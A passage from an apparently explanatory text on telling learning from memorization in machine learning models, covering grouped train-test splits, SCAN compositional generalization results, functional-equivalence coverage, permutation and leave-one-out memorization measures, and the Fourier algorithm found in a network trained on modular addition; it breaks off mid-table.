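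The baseline is the chemical counterpart of the order-blind lookup table. It is stronger evidence than the count of duplicates, because the 2,491 shared molecules are less than 0.4% of the held-out inactives and the baseline never uses inactive molecules from the training set. The benchmark is supposed to test whether a program can find new kinds of active molecule, so a high score from similarity alone is a serious problem. A chemist who wants variations on a known drug could still use this baseline, since similar molecules often behave alike.

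*Refnd* (2026) shows that the choice of split can change which model looks best. In one random split of biological sequences, 1,494 test sequences had a close relative in the training set and only 231 did not. With random splits, the correlation between predictions and true values was 0.065 higher for a neural network than for a linear model. With splits that separated related sequences more strictly and the same training procedure, the linear model did slightly better on average. A random split can therefore favor whichever model is better at exploiting near-repeats.

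### Building a grouped split

A grouped split keeps all related examples on the same side. A researcher can build one as follows:

1. Choose the relation, such as "same two numbers in either order", "same deciding phrase" or "similarity of at least 0.6".
2. Link every two examples that have this relation, and treat everything connected by a chain of links as one group. If molecule A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together, even if A and C look different.
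3. Put the groups in random order and add whole groups to the training set until it reaches the required size.
4. Check the result by counting the held-out examples that still have a relative in the training set. A standard program for clustering sequences didn't fully enforce the intended threshold in the *Refnd* experiments, so this count may not be zero.
5. Run a baseline that memorizes the training examples and knows only the chosen relation. On a successful grouped split of the addition table, the order-blind lookup table falls back to about 1%.

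For addition modulo 97, the mirror relation gives 4,656 groups of two cells and 97 groups of one. A broader relation can make the split impossible. If a researcher linked every two cells that share a number, (3, 95) would join (3, 10), which would join (40, 10), and the whole table would become a single group.

The right similarity threshold depends on the claim being made. Huang and colleagues counted molecules as near-repeats at a similarity of 0.6 out of 1, but they note that drug researchers often discard candidates above 0.35 because they want new structures. A strict threshold can also remove a lot of data. Huang and colleagues decided not to publish a corrected LIT-PCBA because they would have had to throw out large parts of it.

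Grouping also reduces the number of independent tests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which connections inside small transformers carry out a known program. Because some of the programs were related, the researchers kept related cases together when choosing settings on 25 cases and when setting aside 16 for the final test. The network's median score was 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. With only 16 cases, the median is quite uncertain, but 16 near-copies of training cases would have been much weaker evidence of how the network performs on new programs.

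A researcher should plot the grouped curve beside the random one, because near-repeats may raise the random curve and a less varied training set may lower the grouped one. At a training fraction of 20%, the training set for the table modulo 97 contains about 1,700 different unordered pairs under the random split, but only about 950 under the grouped split. The gap between the curves therefore reflects both the easier test questions and the more varied training data in the random split.

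To separate these effects, the researcher can add a third curve, which scores the networks from the random split only on held-out pairs whose mirror is not in the training set. The drop from the random curve to the third curve measures how much mirror pairs raised the score. Any remaining gap between the third curve and the grouped curve comes mostly from the training data, and it should shrink when the training sets contain equal numbers of unordered pairs. For the table modulo 97, a random split at 20% contains about as many unordered pairs as a grouped split at 36%.

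## New combinations that behave like trained ones

To build a grouped split, a researcher must first identify the relation to remove between training and held-out examples, such as containing the same two numbers in a different order. That relation can be hard to spot when examples have several parts. Two computer programs may share no lines yet give the same output for every input. If one is in the training set and the other is held out, a model may get the held-out one right even if it can't work out what a program does when it behaves differently from all those in training.

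### Commands in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time, on random subsets of the commands and tested it on the rest. Each run showed the network 100,000 training examples, counting repeats.

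| Training fraction | Training commands | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 210 | about 5% |
| 2% | about 420 | about 54% |
| 4% | about 840 | about 93% |
| 80% | over 16,700 | 99.7% |

The network had clearly done more than memorize whole commands, since a lookup table of them would get none of the held-out ones right. But SCAN has only 102 commands without "and" or "after", and all the others join two of these phrases. The 2% training set of 420 commands contains each phrase about eight times on average, and Lake and Baroni note that it includes every phrase in the held-out commands. A learner that had memorized the phrases and could join them would therefore get every held-out command right without knowing what "around" means.

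The joined commands also come in equivalent pairs. For example, "walk and jump" and "jump after walk" both produce a walk followed by a jump. At a training fraction of 80%, about four fifths of the held-out joined commands have their partner in the training set, much as with mirror pairs. These partners can't explain the early rise, because at a training fraction of 4% only about one in 25 held-out commands has a partner there.

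Accuracy often collapsed when researchers held out a whole kind of combination from training. Lake and Baroni tested networks on new verbs and longer action sequences. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) tested new combinations of words that the network had already learned well.

| Commands held out | Best accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% | Lake and Baroni |
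| "Turn left" in any longer command | 90.3% | Lake and Baroni |
| "Jump" in any longer command | 1.2% | Lake and Baroni |
| "Jump around right" | 98.4% | Loula and colleagues |
| "Around right" with any of the four verbs | 2.5% | Loula and colleagues |

In the "jump" test, the training set contained the command "jump" on its own, along with every command that used only other verbs. The same test with "turn left" was easier, probably because a left turn is also part of the output for commands such as "walk left". Loula and colleagues found that a network trained on "around right" with other verbs could extend it to "jump", and even one other verb was almost enough. The network could not combine "around" and "right" if it had never seen them together.

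The test of longer sequences also measured how models handle phrases that were absent from training. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* points out that about 80% of the test's held-out commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and was therefore too long to appear in training.

When Lake and Baroni added 8, 16 and 32 longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38%, 78% and 88%. Loula and colleagues found a similar gradual rise with "around right", with 70% accuracy after 64 added commands and a peak at 512. Both groups treat the slow rise as evidence that the networks had not learned a rule. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since each point is an average over five runs and could hide sudden improvements in single runs. The networks' inconsistent mistakes are better evidence. One network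 carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right", which a learner applying a rule would not do.

### Later results on SCAN

Some methods now score almost perfectly on SCAN's hard splits, usually with help from other training or a prompt. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) first trained a transformer on 50 example verbs and then on the original SCAN training set. The model generalized almost perfectly when the second stage could change only the input and output layers, but very poorly when it could change every parameter.

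*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that an OpenAI model, without further training, scored 99.7% on the longer commands with a least-to-most prompt and 16.7% with an ordinary one. The least-to-most prompt supplied much of the method. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), it included eight examples of how to break a command into parts and 14 of how to translate short commands. The result is good evidence that the model could follow a decomposition, but not that it would have found one by itself.

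A model can also learn the general skill from other artificial languages. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that trained on randomly generated grammars and scored 99.6% on all of SCAN. Transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on longer commands and new templates. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), small transformers got nothing right on the "jump" split under any of four training schedules. The hard splits are therefore solvable, but an ordinary network often can't learn to solve them from the SCAN training set alone.

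Success on one hard split doesn't guarantee success on another. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that a method reached 82% accuracy on two of the splits but stayed below 52% on others designed to make the test combinations as different as possible from the training ones.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the held-out examples that a model can reach by swapping parts that behave alike. In the small example below, each question has three parts.

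| Question | Answer | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, mother, city | Leeds | training |
| Ben, aunt, city | Leeds | training |
| Anna, mother, job | nurse | training |
| Ben, aunt, job | ? | held out |

Answering requires finding the person and then looking up the fact. Anna's mother and Ben's aunt are the same woman, Clara, but the training examples never mention her. A model can still learn that "Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" give the same answer when followed by "city". If it treats them as interchangeable, it can answer "nurse".

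Chang and colleagues call two such parts functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

- The training set contains both parts in at least k of the same contexts.
- They give the same answer in every context they share.

In the example, "city" is the only shared context, so the two descriptions of Clara are equivalent for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The k-coverage of a training set consists of every input that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent parts one or more times. Coverage depends only on the data, so a researcher can compute it before training any model.

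A swap based on one context can be wrong. If Eve's boss also lives in Leeds, "Eve, boss" passes the same test as "Ben, aunt", but the boss may not be a nurse.

For the addition table modulo 97, coverage is no larger than the training set. Two different numbers never give the same answer when added to the same third number, so no swaps are available. A network that gets nearly all the held-out cells right must therefore generalize without swaps. Chang and colleagues suggest two other ways to generalize. A model might use a property of an entire operation, such as commutativity, or it might learn an operation at one step of a task and reuse it at another.

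### An experiment with 50 symbols

Chang and colleagues replaced meaningful facts with random tables so that swapping would be the only useful method. One table turned the first two of three input symbols into a hidden symbol, and another turned the hidden symbol and the third input symbol into the answer. With 50 symbols, there are 125,000 possible inputs. Training examples could use only 70% of the cells in each table, which left about 61,000 inputs. The in-domain test combined cells from the training examples in new ways.

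With 5,000 training examples, 1-coverage already included every in-domain test input, so a network that needed only one shared context as evidence could have got them all right. When the researchers trained a randomly initialized GPT-2 model on 10,000 examples for up to 50,000 passes, accuracy still depended heavily on the number of supporting contexts. The model learned well-supported inputs much sooner, and accuracy on those with little support lagged even after very long training.

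Coincidences are one likely reason. For any opening pair of symbols in a random training set of 10,000 examples, the table gives the expected number of other opening pairs that agree with it in every context they share.

| Shared contexts required | Pairs with the same hidden symbol | Pairs with a different hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | about 21 | about 12 |
| At least 2 | about 8 | fewer than 0.1 |

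A learner that relied on a single context would choose the wrong partner more than a third of the time, but a learner that used two contexts would nearly always choose the right one.

Accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, on inputs that needed a table cell missing from training, however long the network trained. The design guaranteed this, because the other cells of a random table give no information about a missing one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks can never predict missing cells correctly, and they do predict them correctly on the addition table.

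In-domain accuracy also jumped as the amount of training data increased. When the researchers trained for only 100 more passes after the network had fitted its training set, the network went from failing to succeeding completely at around 20,000 examples, about a third of the available inputs.

### How the data requirement grows

Chang and colleagues prove how many examples this two-step task requires when there are n symbols. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that generalizes within k-coverage needs about

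N = n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

random examples to get every in-domain input right with high probability. For k of 2 or more, they also prove that somewhat smaller training sets will probably fail on some tasks of this kind. The exponent comes from the following argument, in outline:

1. There are n³ possible inputs, so each is in the training set with probability p of about N/n³.
2. About n opening pairs lead to each hidden symbol. Two of them both appear in a given context with probability p². With n possible contexts, the probability that they share k of them is roughly (np²)^k.
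3. Every opening pair needs at least one partner among the other n or so. This requires n(np²)^k to be about 1, which gives p = n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k).
4. Multiplying p by n³ gives the formula for N.

Even if each pair has one partner, chains of swaps may not connect all the pairs. The proof uses a known theorem that, in random graphs, both conditions start to hold at about the same value of p.

For k = 2, the exponent is 2.25. Doubling the number of symbols then multiplies the required examples by 4.8 and the possible inputs by 8, so the critical training fraction falls by about 40%.

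In experiments with 50 to 200 symbols, the measured exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These values are close to the prediction for k = 2. The test isn't very demanding, though, because some value of k would fit almost any exponent between 2 and 2.5. The similarity across model sizes is more informative, because it means that a bigger model did not slow the growth in data needed on this task.

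A small change to the task made it much harder. When the second symbol also affected the second step directly, two opening pairs were interchangeable only if they had the same second symbol. Networks then failed to generalize fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 inputs, though one reached 96% after 36,000 passes. Training on a large fraction of the inputs therefore does not guarantee that the data contain many useful equivalences.

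### Sequences of string functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied equivalence between whole sequences of operations. They used six functions on strings of letters:

- *sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order.
- *filter* keeps only the vowels.
- *mode* returns the most frequent letter.
- *shift* replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet.
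- *concatenate* joins two strings.
- *union* joins two strings and drops repeated letters.

Sorting a string and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering and then sorting. A model that has trained on one order can therefore answer for the other without working through the steps. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and measure how much of it a split contains as

δ = test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence ÷ all test sequences.

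To find the equivalences, they ran every sequence on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of these inputs, and treated all sequences connected by a chain of links as one class. They then used half the sequences for training and half for testing, and varied δ by swapping members of the classes between the halves.

The main experiment used all six functions in different orders. Small transformers received the function names and the input strings and trained only on the final output. Pruthi and colleagues call these direct models.

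| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy on test sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The models were 90–100% accurate on new strings when they had trained on the sequence, so new strings were not the problem. Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the task, showed the same dependence on δ.

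The result depends on how often two sequences must match to count as equivalent. When the threshold was 95% of inputs rather than 1%, accuracy on the split with no shared equivalences was 84% instead of near zero. Many test sequences still behaved like a training sequence on a large share of inputs but did not count as equivalent under the stricter definition. However, the 1% threshold can group sequences that usually give different outputs. In the examples Pruthi and colleagues show, sequences in the same class also tend to end with the same functions, so keeping whole classes out of training may also keep out certain endings, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

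A second set of functions avoids this problem. Each of its six functions replaces letters according to its own random table, and the researchers found no two sequences of functions that did the same thing. They used a random 80% of these sequences for training. Direct models got 0% of the test sequences right at every length from two to six functions.

Adding a function that does nothing raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. This function can go in any of seven positions in a sequence with six others, so each ordering of the six has seven equivalent versions. In a related experiment, direct models needed to train on at least four or five versions before they generalized to the rest.

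Suppose a learner knows nothing about the individual functions but recognizes a held-out version once it has trained on four others. Under a random split, it would have the learning curve in the last column.

| Training fraction | Held-out versions with at least one equivalent in training | Held-out versions with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 2% |
| 40% | 95% | 18% |
| 60% | 99.6% | 54% |
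| 80% | over 99.9% | 90% |

This curve resembles gradual learning, as the order-blind lookup table's curve does, but on a grouped split the learner would score zero at every training fraction.

### Models trained on the intermediate steps

Pruthi and colleagues also trained step-by-step models, which write out each function's result before giving the final answer. These models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, including those made from random tables. The intermediate results show what each function does, so the model has much less to infer from the final output. Chang and colleagues found a similar benefit when networks had to output the hidden symbols. For a three-step task, this lowered the exponent in the data requirement from 2.58 to 1.76.

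Step-by-step models did much worse on sequences far from their training length. The researchers attribute this mainly to module coverage, meaning how well the training set represents each function in the positions and next to the neighbors it has in the test set. For positions, they measure the mismatch as

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ Pₜₑₛₜ(i at j) log[Pₜₑₛₜ(i at j) / Pₜᵣₐᵢₙ(i at j)],

where k is now the length of the sequence and P(i at j) is the share of sequences with function i in position j. D is zero if the shares are the same in both sets. It is large if, for example, *sort* often comes first in testing but almost never did in training.

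As D rose, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. The most biased training sets also contained fewer distinct sequences, so the researchers ran controls with equally few sequences but no bias. The mismatch in positions still lowered accuracy.

Equivalences made this decline steeper. They also led some step-by-step models to give the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. This didn't happen with the random tables, where the models were as accurate on the full set of steps as on the final answer. To find out whether a model works through a sequence, researchers should therefore score its intermediate results too.

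### Llama 3-8B on LiveCodeBench

Pruthi and colleagues tested the effect on real code by training Llama 3-8B, an open language model from 2024, to predict a program's output. They chose nine functions with six programs each from LiveCodeBench, which includes several people's solutions to each of many programming problems. They made three training sets of equal size, which included four of the six programs for none, five and all nine of the functions, respectively. They then tested the model on programs they had left out.

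Accuracy rose substantially when the training set contained other programs for the same functions, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model wasn't just associating names with outputs.

This is weaker evidence than the results with random tables. There were only nine functions, and the programs differed in length, structure and the libraries they used. A few functions improved without any equivalent programs in training, perhaps because other programs were similar. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence was the only cause. Their result also provides little evidence about much stronger recent models.

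### Whether a learned equivalence is a concept

A model that uses equivalences has done more than memorize. In the example about Clara, the model must infer that two descriptions are interchangeable, and no stored answer contains that fact. A direct model that trains on "sort, then filter" and succeeds on "filter, then sort" may well have the concept of listing a string's vowels in alphabetical order. That concept determines the answer for any new string, regardless of how the instructions are worded.

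The same success is poor evidence that the model has learned what *sort* does in other sequences. A model that hadn't learned this could give the same held-out answers, so premise 2 fails for this broader concept. The random-table results suggest that direct models mostly hadn't learned it. They could reproduce the overall effect of trained sequences but couldn't combine the same functions to produce a new effect.

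Recognizing an equivalence arguably requires some knowledge of the parts. For example, a model has to learn something about a function to see that it does nothing. But a model that fully understood that the function does nothing would need only one version of each ordering, instead of four or five. Some direct models also kept failing when the idle function came first, a position where they had seen it too rarely, so their knowledge of even this very simple function was tied to particular contexts.

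The distinction matters only for some claims. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model will correctly predict the output of programs much like those in the model's training data. Many of the company's future programs will also have equivalents in that data, so a random split is the right test, and removing the equivalents would give too low an estimate. If the claim is that the model can work out what an unfamiliar program does, only programs with a new overall effect are good evidence.

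As with mirror pairs, the training fraction understates the evidence the model has seen, which can make the model seem to need less data than it does. A random 20% of the sequences with an idle function contains at least one version of 79% of the orderings. Researchers should therefore also report the number of different overall functions in the training set.

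## Altered copies of the training set as a test for memorization

*Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) uses a test set in which every image is a slightly altered copy of a training image. This overlap is deliberate, whereas mirror pairs and equivalent programs usually get into a held-out set by accident. A network that has retained details of individual training images should recognize many of the copies.

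For this method, Chaibub Neto defines learning as finding patterns in the training inputs that relate to the labels, such as the typical outline of a coat, and memorization as finding patterns that don't, such as an odd fold in one photograph. This definition of memorization is broader than storing answers, since a network could record the fold without using it to answer anything. Both terms apply only to the training data, and Chaibub Neto treats success on new images separately, as generalization.

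### The permutation test

The method has five steps:

1. Copy every training image, shuffle a fixed share of the pixels in each copy, and keep the original label. Chaibub Neto calls the copies a shared structure validation set.
2. Train the network as usual on the original images with their real labels.
3. Run the originals and the copies through the trained network, and record the activity of its last hidden layer for each image.
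4. Train a simple classifier (in effect a probe) on the originals' activity and real labels, then score it on the copies.
5. Shuffle the labels among the training images. Train a new classifier on the originals' activity with the shuffled labels, and score it on the copies against those same shuffled labels. Repeat this many times.

Suppose image 17 is a coat and one shuffle labels it "pullover". The classifier can't predict this label from the coat's shape. But if the altered copy produces nearly the same activity as the original, the classifier can recognize image 17 and output "pullover", which counts as correct. Scores above chance on shuffled labels therefore show that the last hidden layer contains information about individual images. If the classifier recognizes a share r of the copies and guesses on the rest, its expected score with two labels is r + (1 − r)/2, so a score of 75% would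 mean that it recognized half of them.

The test has four possible outcomes. The scores below are invented, for 1,000 images of each kind and 100 shuffles.

| Verdict | Score with real labels | Scores with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and memorized | 95% | 72–78% |
| Memorized only | 75% | 72–78% |
| Learned only | 90% | 47–53% |
| Neither | 50% | 47–53% |

If the score with real labels is higher than all 100 scores with shuffled labels, the p-value is about 0.01. Chaibub Neto advises against relying on such p-values because the result depends on how many pixels the researcher shuffles.

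### Pullovers against coats

Chaibub Neto tried the method on 1,000 pullovers and 1,000 coats from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Four of the networks had either two or four fully connected layers, with or without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Two were convolutional networks, a type designed for images, again with and without dropout. The last hidden layer always had 16 units. The simple classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each test used 100 shuffles of the labels.

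After a few passes through the data, all six networks scored well above the range of shuffled-label scores when the labels were real. Their shuffled-label scores were highest on copies with 5% of the pixels shuffled and lower at 10%. With all the pixels shuffled, the copies had almost nothing in common with the originals, and both kinds of score fell to about 50%, as expected. The memorization score in the table is the typical score with shuffled labels.

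| Change | Memorization score | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Adding dropout | lower | similar (fully connected networks) |
| Four hidden layers instead of two | lower | similar |
| 10,000 images instead of 2,000 | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Convolutional instead of fully connected | apparently higher | higher |

A lower memorization score therefore did not reliably go with better generalization.

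The fivefold increase in data is the only comparison between dataset sizes, and two sizes are too few for a learning curve. The paper's curves show changes over training, which ran for 100,000 passes for the fully connected networks and 10,000 for the convolutional ones. Even the slight decrease in the memorization score is hard to interpret, because two other things changed with dataset size. With the same batch size, each pass through 10,000 images takes about five times as many steps, and the score usually fell as training continued. The random forest also had to distinguish five times as many images using the same 16 numbers. Either difference could lower the score even if the network retained just as much about each image.

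Chaibub Neto warns that a network's memorization score depends on how many pixels the researcher shuffles. The same network scores higher with 5% of the pixels shuffled than with 10%, and higher still with 1%, so none of these scores is an absolute measure of how much it has memorized. The exception, according to Chaibub Neto, is a network that has memorized nothing, which should score about 50% however many pixels are shuffled. The method is for comparing networks trained on the same images and tested on the same altered copies.

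### Learning from Gaussian noise

In another experiment, Chaibub Neto kept the labels but replaced every pixel with Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. As with random labels, the networks could fit these images only by memorizing them. The verdict was "learned and memorized", not the "memorized only" that Chaibub Neto expected, because the real-label scores on lightly altered copies approached 100%, well above the shuffled range. On independent noise images, accuracy stayed around 50%.

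Chaibub Neto concluded that networks have enough capacity to learn random "label structure" in pure noise. A simpler explanation is that memorizing the labels rearranges the last hidden layer. To fit its training labels, a network must make images with the same label easy to separate from the rest, even if the labels are arbitrary. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, after replacing every label with a random one. In networks large enough to fit the labels, the last-layer activity for images with the same label converged towards a single point. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) likewise found that after a network memorized random labels, its late layers grouped images by those labels, while its early layers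 hardly changed.

A random forest can then easily recover the labels that the network memorized. It does worse with newly shuffled labels, because it has to distinguish between images that the network has moved close together. Under this method, the difference counts as learning, although memorization alone can produce it.

A lookup table could recognize every noise image and its altered copy, but have a last layer that is a single number, 0 for "pullover" and 1 for "coat". With real labels, the classifier would score 100%. With shuffled labels, it could only pick the more common label among the 1,000 images with output 0 and among the 1,000 with output 1, so it would score about 50.9% on average. The verdict would be "learned only" for a program that only memorizes, so a memorization score near 50% doesn't prove that a network has memorized nothing.

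In this method, "learning" means that the last hidden layer separates the training images by their training labels. A network can do this without learning a concept. The noise networks were no better than chance on new cases, so premise 1 fails. Good scores on the altered copies don't change this, because the network has already stored an answer for each original. For real clothing, the evidence that the networks had learned to tell coats from pullovers is their accuracy on independent images, which Chaibub Neto reported only as a sanity check.

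The same rearrangement may explain why memorization scores changed during training. In all but one of the networks trained on clothing images with ordinary gradient descent, the score rose over the first few hundred passes and then fell over many thousands. The pattern could differ with RMSprop, another training method. Chaibub Neto suggested that the networks were forgetting irrelevant details, in line with a theory that training ends with a phase of compression. But *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that later work did not find this phase in networks with ReLU units, which Chaibub Neto also used. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) found that the structure of the images affects the last layer early in training, while clusters based on the given labels appear later. The score could therefore fall even if the network still stores every answer.

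In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) separated memorization from learning a common rule by training 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting parameters. With true labels, the networks made similar predictions for new images. With random labels, or random pixels in place of the images, they agreed on the training set but made confident, conflicting predictions on new inputs. These networks had fitted the same answers without learning the same rule. Disagreement on new inputs is therefore a useful warning sign that needs no extra labels, although agreement wouldn't show that the shared rule was the intended one.

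Attri and Guth also found that extra data can speed up memorization. For random labels, their fitted formula implies that a network needs about 59 passes through the training set to reach 95% training accuracy on 3,125 images, but only about 36 on all 50,000. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so faster fitting on larger training sets isn't evidence that a network has learned a concept.

### Removing an example and retraining

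A more direct way to measure memorization is to find out whether a model still gets an example right when it hasn't trained on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this definition for training example i:

memorization of i = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i).

The probabilities are over random choices in training. For a noise image randomly given one of two labels, the score would be about 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points, the most that memorization can improve on a guess between two labels. For a pair in the addition table modulo 97, the score would be about 99 points for a lookup table and zero for a network that had learned to add.

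Shared structure can distort this measure too. Suppose a lookup table that ignores order has stored both (3, 95) and (95, 3). If a researcher removes either pair, the table can still answer it from the other, so both get a memorization score of zero. To detect this memorization, the researcher would have to remove related examples together, as in a grouped split.

The average memorization score adds little to a learning curve. Averaged over all examples, the first term is training accuracy and the second is held-out accuracy after training on one fewer example, so the average score is the gap between them. The individual scores are more useful because they show which examples the model memorized.

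Measuring each score directly to within about 0.1 on 50,000 examples would also take around 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Each network got a random 70% of the data, so each example was in the training set for about 2,800 networks and absent for about 1,200. They also trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and found that about 32% of examples scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of random examples, so memorizing an unusual photograph can help a network classify similar new ones.

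Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut relevant to Chaibub Neto's method. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only the output layer on each subset, keeping the last hidden layer's activity fixed. This identified 38 examples with scores above 0.25, whereas retraining whole networks identified 18,099. The fixed activity already placed memorized images close to others with the same label, so leaving them out when retraining the output layer made little difference. A test that holds the last hidden layer fixed can therefore miss most of a network's memorization.

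### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

For image classifiers, researchers still use Feldman and Zhang's definition but look for ways to apply it with less computation. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) removes only the 5% of training samples that are hardest to learn. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses substitutes such as how quickly and reliably a model learns each example. For image-generating diffusion models, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes measuring how sharply the loss curves around an example.

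The recent test most similar to Chaibub Neto's is in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026). They gave every training image a fixed random label and trained an extra output layer to predict it, without letting this training affect the rest of the network. On ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It could not fit them when the network had random parameters, so the score depended on what the network had learned. Chaibub Neto's test needs the same control, because even a barely trained network may preserve enough information about an image for a random forest to recognize it. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged the network from retaining information that identifies individual images. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet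 but fell on CIFAR-100.

Language models are usually too large to retrain repeatedly. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapted the with-and-without comparison to documents, but *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) describes verbatim memorization, in which a model reproduces a training passage exactly, as the most popular measure. This measure can mislead because a model can reproduce predictable text without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared passages from a model's training data with similar passages from outside it. OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, correctly completed 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data when the missing part was ten tokens long. It completed passages it had not trained on about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization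 was only good prediction. The outside passages provide a baseline, as Chaibub Neto's shuffled labels do, but this baseline is text that the model can't have memorized.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) avoids retraining by checking whether a passage's ending is also likely after unrelated openings. If it is, the ending may just be common. On 50 passages, this measure correlated at 0.71 with the results of removing each passage and retraining. In the largest models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would count as memorized failed the new test.

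Another approach measures memorization in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which rule out generalization, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 400,000 parameters could store 1.44 million bits, about 23 times the 62,100 bits needed to store every answer in the addition table modulo 97. Such a network could easily memorize the table, so its size is not evidence that it learned the rule.

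Researchers still use altered copies, but often look for failure on them instead of success. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained language models on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, then changed one statement in a puzzle so that its answer changed. Their memorization score is the share of puzzles that a model solves before the change but not after it. The score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people, yet accuracy on new puzzles also rose as the models memorized more, so a model with a high score may still have some real skill. A high score doesn't prove memorization either, as Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learned or Memorized?*, a study of eight code-writing models. A model may fail on an altered problem because it memorized the original or because it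 lacks the knowledge the new version requires.

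## Checking a learning curve against the model's internals

A learning curve records only whether answers are right or wrong, so it can misrepresent what a model has learned. It overstates learning when the model can get held-out answers from stored ones, as a lookup table that ignores the order of its inputs can, and understates it when the model has useful features that its output layer does not yet use well. Researchers can sometimes tell which has happened by working out how the model computes its answers, then removing parts of the computation to see what still works. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition.

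### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, going from one number to the next turns the point by k/113 of a full turn. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113, the calculation for each frequency is:

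1. Represent a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

The logit for c is a weighted sum of its five scores.

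Take 50 + 70 = 120, which leaves 7. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn around the circle. Dropping the whole turns leaves 22 steps, or 70.1°. In the same way, 70 sits at 76 steps, or 242.1°. The identities then give

cos: 0.34 × (−0.47) − 0.94 × (−0.88) = 0.67

sin: 0.94 × (−0.47) + 0.34 × (−0.88) = −0.74

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, or 98 steps. That is the position of 7, since 14 × 7 = 98. The network doesn't need a separate operation to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

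One frequency alone would leave very little margin for error. The number 15 is eight more than 7, which puts it 112 steps away and so almost back at the same place. The other frequencies separate the two numbers. The table shows the scores for three possible answers, with the frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
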